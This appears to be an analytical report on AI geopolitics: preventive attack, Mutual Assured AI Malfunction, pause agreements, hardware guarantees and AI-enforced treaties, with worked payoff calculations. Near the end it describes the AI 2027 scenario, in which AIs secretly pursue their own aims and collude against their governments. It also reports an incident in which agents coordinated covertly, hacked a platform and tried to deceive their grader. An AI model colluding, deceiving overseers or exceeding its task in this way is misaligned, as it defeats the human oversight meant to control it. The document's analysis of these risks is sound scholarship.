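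In the public goods model, such a disagreement can make an alliance fail even when every member sincerely supports the general aim. Suppose nine equal partners have to choose between two versions of the shared goal. Five prefer one version and four the other, and each values its preferred version at 0.15 and the other at 0.05. If all nine fund the majority's version, the five supporters get 1.35 each, more than the 1 they would get alone. The other four get only 0.45 each, so they leave. The remaining five then get 0.75 each and give up as well. A compromise that everyone valued at 0.12 would give each partner 1.08, just enough to keep all nine.

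Disputes over how to divide the gains may be easier to settle if AI makes everyone much richer. Forethought argues that countries will accept a small share if it is worth an enormous amount. This is plausible for money and medicine, but less so for military power and status, which depend on having more than others.

Intelsat paid its members returns on their investment, and awarded their firms contracts in proportion to that investment when the firms' price and quality were competitive. Sharing the proceeds did not keep the members together indefinitely. From the 1970s they set up their own domestic and regional systems. After the Cold War, the United States no longer had much need to win over developing countries with satellites, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

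A change of government can end a shared vision much faster. Suppose each of nine democracies has a 5% chance per year of electing leaders who reject it. The chance that all nine still support it after five years is only 10%. An alliance is therefore unlikely to last long unless it can survive losing a few members.

Forethought argues that a coalition is safer than a single country because few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and the median leader is especially unlikely to. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that five or more would do so is about 0.1%. But this protection requires roughly equal votes. When one country has 52% of the votes, the chance that an authoritarian government controls ordinary decisions is at least the 10% it would be if that country acted alone. The founders' veto covers only major decisions, so the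 protection it gives depends on which decisions count as major.

The wartime atomic partnership shows how quickly such an alliance can break down. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue full atomic collaboration after the war. Within a year Roosevelt was dead and Churchill had lost an election. In August 1946, nine months after the joint declaration on international control, the United States passed a law that cut Britain off from American atomic secrets. Most members of Congress had never seen the 1944 agreement. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958, after it had tested a hydrogen bomb.

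## How opponents resist: preventive attack and deterrence

An opponent that sees another holder or alliance close to a decisive advantage can try to catch up, as Britain chose to do after Congress cut it off from American atomic secrets in 1946. It can also accept the outcome, join forces with others who are falling behind, sabotage the leading project or go to war.

Accepting the leader's advantage is reasonable if the leader has little reason to abuse its power, or if the opponent has other protection, such as nuclear weapons. Catching up is possible if the lag is short or spies can steal the model. A counter-alliance helps only if its members bring what the others lack. Russia could offer China energy and a large nuclear arsenal, for example, but not advanced chips. Sabotage and war become attractive when the other options look hopeless. A state that already has the capability may also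 consider them, to stop others from catching up. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both situations in its classification of states' possible responses.

### Why a good deal can fail

The usual starting point is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on the odds of winning can both do better by dividing the stakes in line with those odds. Let the stakes be worth 1, let p be the probability that state A wins a war, and let cA and cB be the losses that A and B suffer from fighting, whoever wins. A prefers peace if it gets more than p − cA, and B prefers peace if A gets less than p + cB. If p is 0.6 and each side's losses are 0.1, any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

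Rational states can still miss this range because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each gains by bluffing. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere announcement and proof would have revealed Japan's plans. AI developers have a similar problem, since a convincing demonstration of a secret model may also show a rival how to copy or sabotage it.

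The commitment problem arises even when nobody has secrets. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war now would give the winner all 200. The declining side has an 80% chance of winning today but only a 30% chance next year, when its rival will have better AI. Each side would lose 20 by fighting.

| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 | 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 |
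| A deal covering both years | 150 | 50 |
| The most the rising side will really give | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 |

The deal beats war for both sides, but it requires the rising side to hand over 50 next year. By then the declining side could get only 10 by fighting (0.3 × 100 − 20), so the rising side will offer only 10. Even if the rising side gives up everything this year, the declining side ends up with 110, less than the 140 it expects from attacking now. The declining side therefore attacks, although both sides know a better deal exists.

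Waiting would be at least as good as attacking if the declining side still had a 60% chance of winning next year, if war would inflict losses of 60 or more on it, or if it were guaranteed 40 next year. A nuclear arsenal that the rising side could not disable might both make war more damaging and provide that guarantee.

In Fearon's general version the contest goes on for ever. The rising side's chance of winning goes from p1 to p2, both sides value next year's benefits at δ times this year's, and war costs the declining side c. It attacks when

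δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

With p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.43. If war caused the declining side losses worth twice the annual stakes, the right side would be only 0.02. A state that cares about the future will therefore accept heavy losses to avoid a large and lasting decline in power.

On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

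Small concessions can run into the same difficulty when what is in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A state that gives up some of its advanced chips to settle one dispute will likewise be weaker in the next.

A first-strike advantage can also rule out every deal, if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.3, no deal will hold unless the combined costs are at least 0.4 of the stakes. Fearon doubts that this alone explains many wars. The European powers of July 1914, for example, had already lived at peace with the same weapons, a record that new AI weapons would lack.

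Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism operates in all three situations. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) start from the commitment problem in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but after working through three scenarios they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find a state relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version from the American research organisation RAND, reaches the same conclusion.

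According to a summary of the RAND paper by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, four things determine the pressure to attack: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. These factors may explain why a monopolist is the likelier attacker. A monopolist knows what it stands to lose, and its new capability may reduce its losses from an attack, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a rival that may already be stronger.

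The nuclear record supports the low estimate. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials in the early 1960s and Soviet officials in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but neither government went ahead. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far riskier than any attack a state has yet carried out to stop a weapons programme.

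That could change if leaders came to see AI as decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The RAND paper finds that an attack is most likely when leaders hold such beliefs, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

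RAND's crisis exercises provide similar evidence. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Exercises are weak evidence about what a president would do, but they suggest that the belief matters. Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but may also make them readier to fight over it.

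The dominance doctrine may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers. Much depends on whether nuclear weapons would still deter the winner. Some analysts fear that AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's reply that countermeasures could thwart such methods, even if a superintelligence devised them. Fearon's essay appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which also includes an essay by Sarah Kreps on how faster AGI development could make the strategic balance more stable.

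If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed opponent keeps something like the guaranteed 40 in the example and has little reason to attack. But this depends on its leaders knowing they are safe. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage as a source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premise that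 no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

The threat is against the AI project, not against cities. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the possible methods from mildest to most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- anonymous sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
- assassinations of leading researchers
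- conventional missile strikes
- nuclear strikes on AI sites
- a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent

To use any of these in time, a state has to watch its rival's computing and research closely enough to see when a project is becoming dangerous. The red line usually proposed is the point at which AI does AI research itself and each advance speeds up the next. If each state would sabotage a rival project that crossed this line, neither would gain by crossing it, so both should hold back.

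A payoff table in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper describes the race as supporters of racing see it. If neither side races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

The paper uses these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but suppose they measure how much each outcome is worth. If sabotage stops a lone racer with probability s and leaves it with 1, racing alone is worth 4 − 3s on average, which is less than 3 when s exceeds one third. If the project recovers quickly, so that a sabotaged race is still worth 2, racing alone is worth less than 3 only when s exceeds one half.

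Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and gives his confidence in each, using the United States as the leader and China as the opponent:

| Claim | Delaney's credence |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

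Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The first two alone give 42%, above the one-third threshold and below one half, so in this example the deterrent works only if sabotage does lasting damage. Delaney's figures are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the roles could differ. Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI.

Sabotage could also become routine without deterring anyone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a single-round game and finds that both sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The paper then adds repeated rounds, which in many games make restraint easier because players can punish cheating later. Fearon points out that repetition does not help if the loser of one round may be permanently eliminated. States would fear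 that outcome from a rival's superintelligence.

### Whether the threat would work

A state considering a preventive attack needs to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory's originators acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. Suppose a rival's project becomes dangerous in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of these cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Only 32% of their alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

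Delaney replies that a vague line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. An opponent could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show the leader where the line was. These replies are convincing for a slow build-up, but less so for a sudden breakthrough or a leader that advances in steps too small to justify an attack.

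A preventive attack also has to succeed. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit those in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He had made similar criticisms in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), with Rehman and Mueller. A project is harder to stop if it has several sites that can each carry on alone. If the attack on each site independently has an 80% chance of success, the chance of stopping the project is 80% with one site, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

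Delaney answers that today's computing is centralised and relatively easy to destroy. The opponent may also need only to delay its rival long enough to catch up. A government that suspected hidden faults in its models might not dare to use them in weapons, even if the sabotage had failed.

Analysts disagree about whether to protect data centres. The RAND paper that Clark summarises recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work should favour remote sites and cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals can see what is happening and intervene easily. But weaker cybersecurity also makes models easier to steal, and a stolen copy could reach someone intent on destruction.

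Even successful sabotage could lead to war. AI data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on them may look like the start of a larger one. Delaney expects a state to begin with the mildest methods, which leaves time to negotiate. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM becomes unstable if missiles are the only threat left, and better cybersecurity makes that more likely. Repeated sabotage also increases the risk. If each act had a 2% chance of starting a war, twenty would carry a 33% chance.

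Finally, both governments have to believe the theory. China will make no threat unless it expects superintelligence to endanger its survival, and the United States must believe that China expects this. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr sees no sign that either government is thinking in these terms. Chinese experts, by most accounts, expect a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

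Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence as one policy for people who prefer MAIM. But if the RAND findings are right, doing so would make a real attack more likely. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about how states might behave than as a policy for keeping the peace.

Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is mistaken. MAD kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so striking first gained nothing. Under MAIM, each side has to stand ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the two powers watch each other's AI projects closely, keep up in AI themselves, protect their infrastructure and societies against AI attacks, and promise not to attack each other's projects.

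His proposal relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. He concedes that promises alone would be too weak because the two countries trust each other so little. If AI began to improve itself within months, the promises would be fully subject to Fearon's commitment problem, and only the protective measures would still help.

### Whether deterrence survives more holders

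Political scientists have argued for decades about whether deterrence works when more states have nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that the consequences of nuclear war are so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. He also argued that a weak state can deter a strong one with a small arsenal if part of it would survive an attack. He wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that states had time to adjust.

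Scott Sagan answered Kenneth Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), arguing that organisations, not perfectly rational states, control the weapons. Military officers tend to favour preventive war, and military routines can leave weapons exposed or cause accidents. On his view, stable deterrence requires that nobody attacks while a new state is still arming, that both sides' forces can survive a first strike, and that nobody uses a weapon by accident or without authority. He expected many new nuclear states to fail to meet one of these conditions.

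Waltz and Sagan both found evidence in India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. Waltz stressed that the war stayed small, while Sagan stressed that it happened at all and that Pakistan's army had planned the operation that started it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which favours Waltz, but several false alarms and accidents nearly led to disaster, which supports Sagan. With only nine nuclear states, there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

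Waltz's argument is hard to apply to AI because it depends on a state being able to have enough weapons. A country whose surviving warheads could destroy twenty cities can deter a rival that has a thousand more. The second-best AI system, however, might offer little protection against the best, so no holder could be sure when it had built enough. The problem is worse with three holders, because if each insists on being as strong as the other two combined, they cannot all be satisfied unless none has any strength. Waltz's reasoning would still apply if holders relied on nuclear weapons for their safety and AI could not disable those weapons.

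Sagan's worries apply more easily to AI. MAIM calls for sabotage during exactly the period when one side has the capability and the other is still building it. Accidents could include an AI that escapes its operators' control.

The risk of war also rises with the number of pairs of holders, which is N × (N − 1) / 2 for N of them. The table shows the chance of at least one war between holders in fifty years, assuming each pair has the same small, independent risk every year.

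| Holders | Pairs | 0.01% risk per pair per year | 0.1% risk per pair per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 9 | 36 | 16% | 83% |
| 20 | 190 | 61% | Over 99.9% |

To keep twenty holders as safe as two, each pair would have to be about 190 times less likely to fight. The danger is smaller than this suggests where many pairs are friendly. Britain and France are one of the 36 pairs of nuclear states, and nobody worries about a war between them. If nine holders formed two firm alliances, there would be only one hostile relationship, though a quarrel between any two members could then draw in everyone else. Third parties can also discourage attacks, because a holder that weakens itself fighting one rival becomes vulnerable to the others.

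MAIM would work differently with more participants. Each state that fears the leader would rather let another take the risk of sabotage, so a justified attack might never come. The unilateralist's curse also applies to opponents, because one state's mistaken judgment is enough to cause an attack. If each of eight watching states had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack on the ninth was justified, and acted on that conclusion, the chance of at least one unjustified attack would be 34%.

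*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the EA Forum, would extend MAIM to several states that hold the technology and combine it with ideas from earlier plans for central international control. A central body would let the states check the evidence together and share the risk of acting. They would then depend on an agreement as well as on deterrence.

### Attackers whom threats do not reach

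Under MAIM, a holder risks losing its AI project. That matters to a government that hopes to use AI for decades, but not to someone who wants to cause destruction and needs AI only once. A small group is also harder to watch than a national programme with huge data centres, so other states might not discover its project in time to sabotage it.

An ordinary opponent may be just as hard to deter if nobody can identify it. When only two actors hold the technology, the victim of an attack that only a holder could carry out knows who is responsible. With more holders, the victim needs evidence. Suppose all the other holders are equally suspect at first, and the evidence is ten times as likely to point to the real attacker as to any particular innocent holder. With twelve holders, including the victim, the evidence would still point to an innocent holder half the time.

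| Holders | Suspects | Chance that the evidence points to the real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 8 | 59% |
| 20 | 19 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1% |

Few governments would start a war if they were only 36% sure who had attacked them, and an attacker who knows this has little to fear. Retaliating against the wrong holder would be worse than not retaliating, because it would punish restraint and create a new enemy. Better forensic evidence helps, but with a thousand holders, the victim could be 90% sure only if the evidence were nearly 9,000 times as likely to point to the real attacker as to any particular innocent holder.

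Anonymous sabotage makes this problem worse. If the great powers regularly damaged each other's data centres without admitting it, a third party could do the same and let them blame each other, and a destroyer would welcome any resulting war.

Protection works even if the victim never learns who attacked. A hardened power grid resists any attacker, and a vaccine stockpile helps no matter who released the pathogen. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put such measures ahead of winning the AGI race or slowing it down. But they cannot stop an attacker determined to cause destruction if offence is much easier than defence.

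## Agreements between competing holders

Opponents can also agree to hold back. No court can force two great powers to keep such an agreement, so it lasts only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it and can find out what the other is doing.

### When a mutual pause is stable

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the race stops being one once states think losing control of AI would be bad enough.

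In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Racing is faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and runs no such risk. "Pausing" in the model is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a permanent ban.

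A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1 the winner takes everything, and if W is 0 losing is as good as winning. A catastrophe costs both states C, whoever caused it. Let P be a state's chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's, with safety at 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing. Its expected payoff is

P × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (1 − P) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

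P depends on the gap in capability, who races, and how uncertain the technology is. Suppose two rival states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). Each state wins half the time if both race or neither does, and a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The table shows a state's payoff when a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (C = 1) and when it is three times as bad (C = 3).

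| The state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. A promise to pause wouldn't hold, because each side gains by breaking it. When C is 3, a state that breaks a mutual pause falls from 0.50 to 0.33, so the pause is stable. But racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, so two states that distrust each other can remain stuck in a race that neither wants. A state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause when C is 3, or at least 79% likely when C is 2.

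Roussel and colleagues sort such cases into four strategic worlds. For equal rivals with the settings above, their formulas give these boundaries:

| World | What happens | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever each expects | C above 8.9 |
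| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Only with a gap in capability |

Subversion shows why unequal rivals find it harder to agree. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is again 3. The leader does better by pausing whatever the laggard does. But if the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which is worth the risk. The laggard would join a pause only if C were above about 3.6, more than twice the threshold for equals.

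If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold at which equal rivals can sustain a pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore make restraint easier. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has almost the same effect, because neither side can then count on winning a sprint.

The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which favours pausing. If a pause still left a 5% risk of catastrophe, the threshold for equals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.0. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. If a state needed to be 48% sure that all its rivals would pause, one rival that was 80% likely to pause would be enough, but four such rivals would not, because the chance that all four paused would be only 41%.

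They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. These are good evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that any government fears losing control of AI more than losing to a rival.

### Making a promise believable

A pause is hardest to sustain if one side expects to become so strong that it no longer needs the other's cooperation. This is the commitment problem again. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an AI advantage to destroy their independence, which the paper calls "trampling".

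Two things make such agreements unusually difficult. A penalty that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Governments also change, and a president's sincere promise is little evidence of how the next president would behave, or of how the same president would behave with overwhelming power.

Promises become more believable when they cost something. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost:

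| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example | What the rival observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would embarrass it if broken | The vow, and its record of keeping others |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | The money spent |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | Whether the spending continues |
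| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party | The deposit, and who controls it |

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by trampling its rivals. If it has spent 30 on a sunk or instalment cost, it ends up with 70 if it tramples them and −30 if it does not. Trampling is still better by 100, so the government will accept that loss, wait until it is strong enough and then attack. If it instead ties its hands with a penalty of 30 for trampling, it still gains 70 by attacking. The penalty has to reach 100 before a promise not to trample rivals is credible. A refundable deposit of 120 would also work, since the government would forfeit it by trampling and lose 20 overall.

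Damage to reputation alone is unlikely to be a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and other states can do little to a country that no longer needs them.

A rival may not need complete reassurance to refrain from attacking. Suppose it thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as fighting a preventive war, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would abuse that advantage. That makes the chance of being trampled 18%, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower only the chance of abuse, to 30%, the chance of being trampled falls to 9% and the rival waits.

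Patell and Guest suggest several measures the United States could start on now. It could write respect for sovereignty into the published documents that define how its AI models should behave, or give Congress more control over the use of force. The wording of such a law would matter. One earlier bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-assisted first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A rival could read the documents and the law, but could not easily tell whether the government also kept an unrestricted copy of the model.

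### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

More speculative measures, such as escrow, would give a rival something physical to inspect. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. Patell and Guest's best candidate is AI chips, which could sit in a country the United States did not control while American companies used them remotely. A rival could count the chips and see who guarded them. If the host noticed an American attack, it could destroy the chips, so the United States would have to seize them at the same time as it struck its victim. However, a deposit large enough to restrain a country with a decisive advantage may be far more than any government would agree to now.

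Drexler's active shields would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A rival would have to inspect them, confirm that nobody could remove the restriction, and check that the United States was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. The weapons' sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, because an American commander might fake an attack to unlock the weapons and an adversary might hide a real one. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location, which is easier than determining who started a war. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to stop officers from firing without authority, but those locks don't restrain the government.

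Automatic degradation is a penalty that takes effect without anyone deciding to impose it. A switch might cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The rival would need to inspect both the switch and the sensors, and the United States would need to be sure that the rival could not trigger them with forged evidence. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a legal version of this kind of penalty. If one participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Restoring power to data centres in the middle of a crisis is harder than lifting sanctions.

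Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such measures today. The measures could become more attractive if preventive war looked likely, but the two governments would also find it hardest to inspect each other's weapons then.

### Guarantees built into chips

Parties to an agreement on AI can inspect each other's chips more easily than each other's intentions. In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sealing each advanced chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small security processor. The processor could prove what the chip had done, such as how large a model it had trained, without revealing the model. It could also block computations that broke an agreed rule.

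Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that such chips could support. One, a balance-of-power guarantee, would prevent any state from getting far ahead in AI. States might cap the size of training runs, share access to the best models, or give each bloc the power to switch off much of the other's computing. A rival would observe readings from the chips or hold a veto of its own.

Under a sovereignty guarantee, one state may get far ahead but may not threaten the others' survival. The leading state might promise not to develop technology that would defeat the others' nuclear weapons, or to use AI-controlled weapons only for defence. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in this way in 1972, and the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. New technology makes such a promise harder to check, because an unexpected discovery could defeat a nuclear deterrent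 without a missile shield, so inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research effort.

Leaders and laggards will probably want different guarantees. A leader would much rather promise to respect laggards' sovereignty than accept a balance of power, because the promise lets it keep most of the benefits of its lead. A laggard has reason to insist on a balance of power while it can still bargain, because by the time a sovereignty guarantee failed, it would be too weak to demand a different one.

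Some of the parts already exist. Companies sell security processors and tamper-resistant hardware, and Aarne and Petrie point to open-source projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 that an international design could build on. In 2025 these components were promising but did not amount to a system that the United States and China could both trust. The enclosure is the weakest part, because nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure. If the two countries could not agree on a design, each might supply its own processor, and the chip would shut down whenever the two processors disagreed. The countries would also need inspectors in factories, a register of chips and a way to deal with the many chips already in use.

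Inspection works much better against large violations than small ones. If inspectors test one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised chips, a 99% chance with 5,000, and only a 1% chance with ten. Training a powerful model in secret would take many chips, but stealing a finished one might take a single compromised device. Chip inspections could therefore help enforce a pause agreed between governments while doing little to keep a model away from someone who wants to cause destruction.

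The agreement could provide only for verification, or it could also have the chips enforce its rules. With verification alone, a state could withdraw overnight. Chips that accept new rules only when most members have signed them would keep enforcing the old rules after a state withdrew. To escape those rules, the state would have to manufacture new chips, which would give the others time to respond.

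### Treaties enforced by AI

An AI could enforce rules that are too complicated to build into a chip. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, the United States and China each rely on a superhuman AI, and the two systems negotiate an end to the arms race. They jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which replaces both. Neither government has to trust the other's AI, because each believes its own AI helped design Consensus-1.

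Such a system could inspect a rival's laboratories and report only whether they complied, whereas a human inspector might leave with secrets. It could also watch millions of chips at once and apply the treaty to technology that its drafters did not foresee.

In the scenario, however, the treaty is a sham, because both AIs secretly have their own aims and design Consensus-1 to serve those aims instead of the two governments. Consensus-1 later kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, only the Chinese AI betrays its government, in return for a share of the future.

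The scenario illustrates the danger of collusion but cannot show how likely it is. Suppose each side's AI has a 20% chance of being secretly disloyal. If the two chances are independent, there is only a 4% chance that both AIs are disloyal, and a loyal AI could often expose a disloyal one. But there is a 36% chance that at least one is disloyal, which may be enough for a betrayal like the one in the second ending. The two chances also may not be independent. If the two countries use similar training methods, or one has copied the other's model, the chance that both AIs are disloyal could be close to 20%.

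An incident in July 2026 gives this worry some support. OpenAI agents taking a security test began to communicate through a shared software repository and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. They then tried to deceive the automated grader. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* adds that some agents sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group. The case shows that AIs can coordinate in ways nobody asked for, but it does not show that rival governments' AIs would cooperate, because these agents came from one company and shared a task.

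Intent alignment would remove most of the danger. Governments unsure of it could limit the damage by using AIs with different origins and relying on chip readings that people could check for themselves. They would also have to ensure that each AI helped build only successors that still followed the treaty. Patell and Guest warn that an AI whose goals resist change in this way would be harder to correct if those goals were wrong.

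The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, has since proposed *AI 2040*, a plan in which governments slow AI development through an international effort. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in reality it may be better to start with rules inside one country.

### The companies' attempt to slow down

AI companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since each may want to slow down only if its competitors do. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, written before 2026, proposes a solution in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and several of them would pause if a model failed. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support an international effort.

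On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that safety work needed time to catch up. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quoted his view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, setting joint standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and trying to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

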